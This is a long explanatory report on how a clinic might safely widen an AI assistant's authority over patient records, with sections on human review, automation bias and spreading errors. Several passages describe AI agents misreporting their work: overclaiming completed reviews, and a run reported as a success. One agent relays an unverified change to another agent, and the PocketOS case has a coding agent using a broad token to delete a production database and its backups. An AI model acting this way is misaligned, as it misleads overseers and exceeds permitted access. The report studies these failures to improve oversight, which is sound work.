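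Extra safeguards do not necessarily stop this. When a system has several, a lapse in one usually has no visible effect, so nobody corrects it, and under cost pressure the safeguards tend to weaken together. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew had each made sensible savings, and none of them could see how these combined. The clinic's staff would be making the same kind of mistake if the clerk approved changes quickly because the nurses will notice a wrong number, and the nurses stopped asking because a clerk approves every change.

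Rasmussen's model fits the everyday pressures of an office well, but it is a way of thinking drawn largely from accident reports. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned it into a computer simulation that reproduced the drift he described. The simulation shows that the idea is coherent, but not that most organisations behave this way. Organisations can lose human checks through drift, but they can also remove them deliberately, as the Australian government did in Robodebt, its scheme for recovering welfare debts.

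He doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt and use them up, and he thought that safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the effort. He preferred to make the boundary explicit and visible to the people working near it. For the clinic, this might mean a screen in the records office that shows which updates the assistant may save on its own, how many of this week's checks are still undone, and how close the error count is to the trigger.

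### Six small steps

A rule applied to each step separately can miss a large total change. Suppose the clinic flags any proposal that would raise expected harm by 50% or more, then widens the assistant's scope six times, raising expected harm by 40% each time. None of the six proposals is flagged, but together they raise expected harm to about 7.5 times its original level.

| Widening | Expected harm a month | Rise since the last step | Rise since the start |
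|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | – | – |
| 1 | $140 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | $196 | 40% | 96% |
| 3 | $274 | 40% | 174% |
| 4 | $384 | 40% | 284% |
| 5 | $538 | 40% | 438% |
| 6 | $753 | 40% | 653% |

After six rises of 40%, expected harm is about 7.5 times what it was (1.4^6), and the rule has never flagged anything. The rises multiply because each one applies to the already increased total. Expected harm is the product of volume, the error rate, the share of errors that staff miss and the harm each missed error does, so raising each of those four by 40% nearly quadruples it.

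The remedy is to compare each proposal with the original baseline as well as with the last step. If the clinic also flagged any proposal that would raise expected harm above twice its starting level, the third widening would need a fresh decision. The clinic should therefore never replace the first gate's figures with newer ones.

A rise in errors is also easier to detect by comparing with the baseline than with the previous step. If the assistant's error rate starts at 0.5% and one step raises it to 0.7%, the clinic would need to check about 23,000 phone number updates before the step and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 6,000 updates a month, that is nearly four months' work on each side. No clinic would do this, so it would probably conclude after every step that nothing had changed. If the error rate rose to 7.5 times the baseline, or nearly 3.8%, a few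 hundred checks on each side would be enough to detect it.

A flag should prompt a discussion, but it doesn't have to settle it. If the harm per update stays the same, going from 40 updates a day to 300 multiplies expected harm by 7.5, but it also saves 7.5 times as much typing. The clinic should therefore look at the harm per update as well as the total. If only the total has risen, the assistant is doing more work about as safely as before. If the harm per update has risen too, the clinic has accepted less safety and should be able to explain what it gained in return.

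### The case for widening faster

Gates, trials and expiry dates all take time, and approving every update is expensive. Suppose the assistant gets 0.5% of cases wrong, a check takes two minutes and catches two errors in three, and each error that gets past review costs the amount assumed earlier ($50 for a wrong phone number, $20,000 for a wrong allergy). The table compares approving every case with checking one in five.

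| | Phone numbers | Allergy entries |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a month | 6,000 | 300 |
| Checking time saved by sampling | 160 hours, or $4,000 | 8 hours, or $200 |
| Errors missed when clerks approve every case | 10 | 0.5 |
| Errors missed when clerks check one in five | 26 | 1.3 |
| Cost of the extra missed errors | $800 | $16,000 |

For phone numbers, a manager who waits an extra year to be safe spends $48,000 on checks that prevent less than $10,000 of harm. Each month of unnecessary delay therefore costs the clinic about $3,200 net.

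Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* that most organisations use AI for isolated, low-risk jobs, and that this caution discourages the experiments that would show larger benefits. They expect more from automating a whole workflow, with people directing several agents at once, than from helping individuals with parts of it. At the clinic, an assistant that updates the patient record but leaves a clerk to retype the same number into billing has removed only part of the chore. Their argument deserves some weight, but it rests mainly on their own experience building such systems, and several of them work for consultancies or AI companies. They also list unclear ownership of workflows among the main obstacles, which is a reason to name a process owner before widening the assistant's authority.

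Widening the assistant's authority faster also produces evidence sooner. At 200 cases a day, the clinic can collect the 299 it needs in less than two working days. It can learn some things only by trying them. For example, while staff approve every update, the clinic can't measure how quickly they would find an error in one that nobody had approved.

Anthropic argues that people already give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". When its own staff used Claude Code, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic advises governments against requiring approval of every action, since this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. However, Anthropic sells these agents, and The Decoder notes that Microsoft's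 chief executive and OpenAI promote a similar view. The figures also cover only programming. Anthropic says that checking an agent's output in medicine may take considerable effort, so trust may grow more slowly there.

The best response for phone numbers is probably to speed up the gate. The clinic can do this without weakening the triggers, by assembling the evidence on past cases while the previous trial is still running and deciding on the day the results arrive.

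### The case for stopping where it is

The opposite is true for the allergy column. Checking fewer entries would save the clinic $200 a month but add about $16,000 of expected harm. Even if the assistant made only a tenth as many errors, the extra harm would be about $1,600. With only 300 entries a month, the clinic would also struggle to show that the assistant was that accurate.

In such a case, the clinic can leave the assistant at its present stage without setting a date for the next one. An organisation does not have to reach the fifth stage, and many of the time savings come early. Under the assumptions above, approving a prepared entry takes a third of the time it takes to type one, so the clinic already has two-thirds of the possible saving before it reduces review.

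A decision to hold also needs a review date, because a better model or a safer allergy screen might change that decision. Checking can also lapse while the task's official stage stays the same, because a clerk who has approved hundreds of correct entries may stop reading them. The clinic's 300 allergy entries a month come to about 15 a day, few enough for the clerk to compare each one with the form, but she could not do that for long with 300 phone numbers a day.

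## Designing human review that catches errors

A clerk's approval is useful only if she would notice and reject a wrong update. Many organisations depend on people to do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. How many errors people catch depends on what they review, when they review it, and how many correct cases they see for each wrong one.

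### Five forms of review

Suppose the clinic's assistant now prepares all 400 daily updates and gets 1% of them wrong, or four a day. A clerk who spends 30 seconds on each update needs 3 hours 20 minutes to review them all. If she catches 70% of the errors, 1.2 a day still get through.

The clinic could also review only some updates, or review them at a different time. The table assumes that the clerk always catches 70% of the errors in the updates she reviews.

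| Form of review | What it can catch | When | Clerk's time a day | Errors caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every update | Anything the approval screen shows | Before saving | 3 h 20 min | 2.8 |
| Approval of risky updates only, say 40 | The same, but only in the kinds of update that the clinic listed as risky | Before saving | 20 min | 0.28 |
| Live monitoring | Wrong turns along the way, such as opening a relative's record | During the work | 6 h 40 min, if each update takes the assistant a minute | 2.8, if the clerk stays alert |
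| Sampled review of 5%, or 20 updates | Anything visible in the saved records | Hours or days after saving | 10 min | 0.14 |
| Review of exceptions, say 20 | Cases that the assistant itself doubts | Before saving | 10 min | Between 0 and 2.8 |

Requiring approval for everything catches the most errors, at a cost of about $30 in clerk's time per error caught. If each check takes two minutes, as assumed earlier, the cost rises to about $120. A missed phone-number error costs the clinic $50, so whether full review is worthwhile could depend on how quickly the approval screen's layout lets clerks check each item. But very quick checks may catch fewer errors.

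Requiring approval only for risky updates catches a tenth as many errors as requiring it for every update, but those may be the errors that matter most. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions, while low-risk navigation may need only a log and a check afterwards. However, an error can make a harmless update risky. For example, a new phone number saved to the wrong patient's record would look like routine work.

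Live monitoring can reveal mistakes that leave no trace in the result. But the reviewer has to watch for as long as the assistant works, and a clerk may not react in time to stop a one-click save.

A 5% sample contains one error every five days on average, and the clerk would catch one about every seven days. Sampling is therefore a poor way to remove isolated errors, but it can detect a breakdown. If a redesigned form raised the error rate to 20%, a clerk checking 20 updates would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one error on the first day. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians checked a similar share of AI-written notes, 356 of 7,545 (4.7%), for four types of error.

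Reviewing just the cases that the assistant flags as uncertain works only if those are the cases it gets wrong. Such a review would not have caught the seven-digit insurance number in LegacyWorld, because the agent reported that run as a success.

Commercial products already combine several forms of human review. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. The clinic could likewise approve 40 risky updates, review 20 exceptions and sample 20 of the rest, all in 40 minutes a day.

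### Accepting a wrong suggestion

The assumed catch rate of 70% could be too high because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when evidence shows that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

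| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The "AI" was simulated and was wrong far more often than the clinic's assistant, so the percentages don't apply to the clinic.

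Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. Right advice corrected a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure did not make wrong advice more likely to overturn a correct judgement, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Training or the academy's selection of cadets may explain the gap.

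Some evidence also suggests that people resist bad advice better when doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Supervising cardiologists usually noticed the fabrications, and cardiologists working with the system made fewer errors overall. It is encouraging that the clinic's clerks know their work, but this may not be enough, because the radiologists knew theirs too.

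Automation bias also affects how the clinic should present exceptions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on cases where the AI was wrong. They were right 62% of the time alone, 50% with the AI's advice, and 55% when the system withheld advice it was unsure of. However, withholding advice also increased false negatives. When the clinic's assistant is unsure of an address, it should probably show the clerk the form without a suggested answer, so that she has to read it herself.

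### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

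Showing fewer prompts seems the natural remedy. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, including buying travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

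One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose a rule in advance, "allow", "ask" or "never", for each of four kinds of action.

| | Approve every action | AI model screens actions | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
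| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The AI model referred ten actions to the participants, including all seven that they should have questioned. Participants who received these prompts still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so fewer prompts evidently did not make them much more careful.

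The rules did worst because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. All three groups felt highly in control.

Yan's sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to show much about fatigue that builds up over weeks. Some participants may also have wanted the extra help, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which more than 80% in each group approved. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment. Still, the results suggest that people often approve a plausible action they never asked for, even when they are fresh. If the clinic's assistant must never merge records, the clinic should remove its permission to do so rather than rely on a clerk to refuse.

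Some approval prompts fail because they give the reviewer too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison, accompany the rarer kinds of approval, while most everyday prompts show a single line of raw command. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), in commercial products the only alternative to asking the user is often an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over.

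### Looking for errors that hardly ever occur

A reviewer at the clinic sees about 99 correct updates for every wrong one. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. The miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common.

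The miss rate rose when Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students. If each of three reviewers independently has a probability p of being right, their majority verdict is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. For example, when p is 48.9%, the majority is right 48.4% of the time.

Comparing an address with a form is easier than recognising a cancerous cell, so clerks should miss far fewer than half the errors. But the clinic's errors are ten times rarer than the students' cancerous cells. If the clinic uses two reviewers, it should send an update back when either objects. Two clerks who each miss 30% of errors would together miss 9% if their misses were independent, but they probably aren't, because both clerks see the same long run of correct updates and the same badly written forms.

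Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Participants also labelled images with known answers, which were mixed in to give them feedback. When half of these images were cancerous instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. The clinic could copy this by starting each review session with ten practice updates, half of them wrong, and showing the clerk the answers. She might then raise more false alarms, but each would require only a second look at the form.

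### What a reviewer needs

To catch errors, a reviewer needs independent evidence, time, competence and the power to refuse.

Independent evidence means the patient's form and the actual change, not the assistant's description of what it did. The approval screen should put the form beside the old and new values, list every field that would change, and show what the assistant left out. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that omissions can be especially hard to identify because the reviewer has to notice what is absent. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

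The time that review takes is easy to underestimate. In a simulation that the same review cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of a patient portal in which doctors had more editing to do because AI-drafted replies contained errors and superfluous details. If a careful check takes as long as the task, the assistant saves no time, and the clerk will be under pressure to check less carefully.

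A competent reviewer at the clinic knows, for example, that a term-time address may be out of date and why a confidentiality flag matters. A temporary worker could check whether two numbers match but might not know either of these things.

A clerk who is allowed to refuse still has a reason to approve if approving takes one click and refusing means filling in a report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The clinic should let the clerk correct a field on the approval screen, and should not set her a target for approvals per hour. She also needs a way to stop the assistant altogether when the same error keeps appearing.

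### How experienced developers check agents

Software developers have had more practice than most at supervising agents, so their habits are a reasonable guide to what office staff may do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They restricted what it could do, for example by listing files it must never delete. They then drafted a plan with it and split large tasks into small, testable pieces. They rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the pieces were small and quick to finish.

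The developers discussed checking the finished code more than any other form of oversight, and it was hard work. They understood code less well when they had not written it, and after every correction they felt they had to recheck everything in case the agent had changed something else. To save effort, they used four shortcuts, all of which have counterparts at the clinic.

| Developers' shortcut | What it might look like at the clinic |
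|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did | Reading "I will update the home address" and not looking at the saved record |
| Treating code that passes its tests as correct | Trusting a "saved successfully" message |
| Glancing over the output or a summary of it | Checking that the new address looks like an address |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Accepting the name of an insurer that the clerk has never heard of |

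One developer also felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, although both could make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and this view has some merit. Relying on tests is sensible if the tests are good. At the clinic, software can run the task contract's checks on what changed, and it won't get tired. The clerk then only has to judge whether the assistant has read and interpreted the form correctly. Relying on the plan is harder to defend, because the agent may not have followed it.

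The developers also reviewed code more carefully when errors would matter more. One working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study of software practitioners, similarly found that oversight varies with risk, complexity, trust and time pressure.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and they delegated fairly small tasks. The developers' descriptions of their work in interviews may also differ from what they actually do.

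In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) logged the actions and tracked the gaze of 36 participants as they completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed the available checks, or code with a hidden defect that passed them. Participants readily identified faulty code after a visible failure, but they often missed hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, while others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A clinic therefore learns little by asking clerks whether they are checking carefully.

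### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies now design and deploy agents damages people's ability to supervise them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents need human oversight while they work, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance and checking only the output misses some errors.
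2. This oversight demands more than people can sustain. A user has to pursue her own goal, follow a fast and voluminous stream of steps, and judge each request as an expert would.
3. The better the agent performs, the less the user practises the task and the less she knows about its current state. She is then least prepared for the rare cases that most need her. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.
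4. Developers may treat approvals as evidence of success and train agents on them. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". They propose six groups of remedies, which the clinic could apply as follows.

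| Remedy | An application at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | For confidential patients, the clerk enters the address from the form before she sees the assistant's version |
| Careful choice of decisions | Software checks which fields changed, and the clerk reviews related updates together |
| Monitoring of the review itself | The clinic plants known errors and watches for checks that become faster while approvals stay high |
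| Training and exercises | Clerks practise on typical errors and still do some updates by hand |
| Limits on workload | Clerks take breaks and rotate between reviewing and other work |
| Better role design | The reviewer does not answer for the backlog, and managers reward careful checking |

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that agents do only modest harm to people's thinking and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

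Better explanations and logs can help reviewers catch errors, but they aren't enough. A user whose attention is fading will also struggle to read explanations carefully, and explanations can make her trust the agent too much. No interface can make up for an overlong shift or an unqualified reviewer.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has yet demonstrated the most optimistic prospect, agents so well aligned with human intentions that they need no oversight. They add that training on human preferences could make matters worse if the people giving feedback no longer check carefully.

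The objection about adaptation deserves more weight than the paper gives it. Some of the paper's evidence comes from self-reports and a study of essay writing, and the cardiology trial shows that competent reviewers can catch most serious errors. The paper describes the feedback loop in step 4 only as a possibility. Passi also co-wrote the interview study that the paper cites repeatedly, so the two are not independent. Still, the experiments on automation bias and rare errors support the narrower claim that adding a person to a process doesn't by itself make it safe. Most of the remedies are cheap enough for the clinic to try. Whether clerks lose their skills over the years is a separate question.

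Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. The clinic should give its clerks the same written assurances about this data as about the recordings.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The clinic can measure how many errors a clerk catches by planting wrong updates in her normal queue and counting how many she rejects. The software must discard every planted update, even if she approves it, so that none reaches a real record. The clerks should know that the clinic does this, but not which updates it has planted.

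Suppose the clinic plants four errors a day. After two and a half weeks it has planted 50, and the clerk has caught 35, or 70%. With so few planted errors, the 95% interval for her catch rate runs from about 56% to 81%. If the assistant makes four real errors a day, she misses between about 0.8 and 1.8 of them a day. If she had caught 140 out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%, but planting 200 errors at this pace takes ten weeks.

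The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as swapped digits, a missing flat number or an address entered in a relative's record. Obviously absurd errors would only inflate the catch rate. The clinic should also count each type separately, because the overall rate can hide a serious problem. A clerk who finds 34 of 40 typing errors but only one of ten updates to the wrong patient's record still catches 70% overall.

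Planting errors can itself raise the clerk's catch rate, because four planted errors double the number in her queue and people tend to miss fewer errors when errors are more common. If the clinic plants errors for a month and then stops, her catch rate may fall. It is better to keep planting them, which takes her two minutes a day.

The clinic can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors the assistant makes in total. If the clerk corrects 2.8 real errors a day and catches 70%, the assistant makes about four a day. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the true number could be from 3.5 to 5.

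Planted errors are most useful when corrections fall. If the clerk starts correcting only 1.4 errors a day, the assistant may have improved, or the clerk may have stopped reading closely. The records manager would probably prefer the first explanation, since it supports reducing review. If the clerk still finds 70% of the planted errors, the assistant has probably improved. If she finds only 35%, the assistant is making as many errors as before, and the clerk needs a break, a different task or a better screen.

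## Containing errors that spread through records and systems

Some errors will get past every reviewer. One wrong phone number at the clinic usually does little harm, but errors can spread in four ways. A mistake in one step can feed into the next. A faulty rule can repeat the same mistake for hundreds of patients. Other systems can copy a wrong record, and one AI agent can accept another's wrong output as fact.

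### From one step to the next

Suppose the assistant misreads the patient number on a form and opens the wrong record. It then enters the new address, saves the record and marks the form as processed. These later steps all work, but two patients now have wrong addresses, and no form is left in the queue to alert anyone. The task contract guards against this by requiring the date of birth to match as well.

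The earlier figure of 82% for a run of 20 steps, each working 99% of the time, applies when failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at the others. This is rarely true in an office.

Without that assumption, the success rate could be much higher than 82% or slightly lower. If each step still fails 1% of the time but the failures always fall on the same updates, 99% of updates succeed. In the worst case, no two failures ever fall on the same update, and 80% succeed.

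The larger risk is that the failure rate doesn't stay at 1%. After a first mistake, later steps work from wrong information and may fail much more often. A redesigned form can also make one step fail every time, so that no update on that form succeeds, however reliable the other 19 steps are.

### Twenty edits to one document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how damage accumulates when a model keeps editing the same document. They tested 19 models on their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and Python code.

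The method uses edits that a second instruction can reverse. For example, a model first splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every edit. Each document went through ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and any damage carried over from one to the next. The model also received several documents on related topics that it didn't need for the edits, as might happen in an office.

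A program compared the final document with the original by breaking both into their parts, which for a recipe were the ingredients, steps and tips. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg did not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowered the score considerably.

The table compares the results with a constant-compounding prediction, which assumes every round trip does as much proportional damage as the first. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip, so the prediction after ten is 0.943^10, or about 56%.

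| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Actual score after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

The losses were serious, but all five models did better than constant compounding predicts. One likely reason is that some documents are much easier than others. Suppose half of them never lose anything, and the other half lose 11.4% in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten it is 65%, because the easy half is still intact.

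Repetition also seems to have slowed the losses. Most documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so the models had to repeat some. In a separate test on one document from each of 50 domains, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% when it repeated a single edit for all ten round trips and 66.9% when the edits varied. That is mildly reassuring for an assistant that always follows the same procedure. But when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 fell below 60% and was still losing content.

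A short trial would have predicted these results poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions, but were nearly 16 points apart by the end.

Most of the damage came from occasional round trips in which a document lost at least ten points at once, although the averages make it look gradual. These large losses made up about 80% of GPT-5.4's total, and 55% of its runs had at least one. An office that gave it 20 documents to edit in this way could expect sudden large losses in about 11 of them. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones more often altered it, which is harder to notice because the document stays about the same length.

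At the clinic, this matters most for documents that the assistant edits repeatedly, such as a staff rota or a price list. Most of the 400 daily updates are to different patients' records, so an error in one record doesn't carry over to the next edit. The assistant also doesn't need to rewrite a whole record to change a phone number.

That difference is the main reason to be careful about applying the scores to real products. In the main test, the models had no tools and had to write out the complete modified files. Laban and colleagues then gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse, by an average of six points, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. But even with these tools, the models often wrote out whole files. An assistant that can replace one word or one cell can't damage the rest of the document by retyping it, and the experiment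 provides little evidence about such a tool. But *DocOps* (2026), another benchmark of document work, identifies a related failure in which agents complete a local edit but lose track of the document's overall state.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test rather than a measure of products in use, and argues that real systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. This is plausible, but it gives no figures for such systems, some of which Microsoft sells. The study also has no human baseline. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and progress had been fast, with the final score rising from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The exact scores are therefore less useful to an office than the conditions that made them worse. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4%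 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% on those ten times as long. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its main score to 77.8%. An office can easily apply both findings by keeping files short and giving the assistant only the ones it needs.

### One rule, 600 records

A faulty rule can do more damage than a series of unrelated mistakes. Suppose one of the clinic group's sites, which sends in a tenth of all updates, prints a new form with the emergency contact's phone number where the patient's used to be. The assistant has learned to take the first number on the page, so it saves the emergency contact's number as the patient's for every form from that site.

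The damage is easy to calculate:

Wrong records = updates a day × share wrong × days until somebody finds the problem

At 400 updates a day, 10% of them wrong, 600 records would contain errors by the time the problem is discovered after 15 working days. That delay is plausible because a relative's phone number looks like any other, and when the clinic rings it, someone who knows the patient answers and may pass on the message.

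The assistant could have passed every earlier test, since all the test cases used the old form. A clerk who sampled 20 updates a day would probably find one of the errors on the first day, but she would also have to report it as a possible pattern. If she only corrected the number, the assistant would repeat the mistake the next morning.

Errors multiply when other systems copy them. If the billing system, the reminder service and a shared regional record each take every update, the 600 wrong records produce 1,800 wrong copies. Correcting the clinic's own record may not correct the copies. For example, the billing system might accept new patients' numbers automatically but hold changes for a person to approve. If two systems exchange data in both directions, the old error can be copied back overnight and overwrite the correction.

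### When one agent relies on another

Errors can spread by a fourth route once an organisation has several agents. At the clinic, one might read the forms, a second update the records and a third send reminders. Each works largely from what the previous one passes on.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of how agents respond to false accusations of error, describes a finance case in which an employee pasted in a line claiming that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. The employee told the agent to have a second agent edit the file. The company's records showed that 0.92 was the approved rate for the period, and only an external Treasury feed could show a later change. GPT-5.6 Sol immediately relayed the instruction. The second agent then replaced the correct rate and confirmed that the file contained 0.88.

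That confirmation was accurate but useless, because it checked the file against the instruction without checking the instruction against the Treasury feed. Grok 4.5 did read the records, but it also told a second agent to make the change. The run ended before anything happened. Across the study, GPT-5.6 Sol admitted a fault and then damaged correct work in about 35% of runs. These runs all began with a false accusation, so the figure doesn't show how often such damage occurs in ordinary work.

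Warnings can also lose their force as they pass between agents. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) distinguishes between information that is still available and information that still controls what happens next. Suppose the clinic's first agent finds a confidentiality flag and writes, "Do not change this address until a nurse confirms it." A summary for the second agent might read, "The address may be confidential." The second agent would then know about the flag but have no instruction to wait for the nurse.

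An agent's report that it has checked everything is weak evidence too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents reviewed large collections of documents containing hidden problems, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable left 128 reviews incomplete, and in 87 of them (68%) they explicitly claimed to have done more than they had. Another agent that acts on such a report treats the unread documents as safe.

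The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors give a hypothetical example of how these failures could combine. A small flaw in coordination makes a group of agents repeatedly replan and hand work back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some tasks fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented results that other agents accept as true. One agent then chooses a faulty or malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread through the group because the agents trust each other's messages.

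The clinic's best protection is to have the second agent read the original form rather than rely on a summary. Conditions that must never weaken should be built into the software. If the database blocks changes to a confidential address without a nurse's login, it doesn't matter how the first agent worded its warning.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

A case from April 2026 shows how quickly an agent can damage live business data. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups with a single command in nine seconds.

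AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April and says the agent had been working in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes. The agent reportedly used a broadly scoped token, a kind of password for software, to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab described the same events from Railway's side. The agent found a long-lived token on disk and sent a deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface, which carried it out at once with no way to undo it. Railway had built a 48-hour delay for people making the same deletion on its website, but the programming interface didn't have that safeguard.

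The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Particle News, an aggregator, reports that PocketOS staff rebuilt bookings from payment receipts and email logs during the outage, and that Railway eventually recovered the data from off-site backups. Abdelwahab confirms the recovery. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, and Tom's Hardware interpreted Railway's account as an admission of some responsibility.

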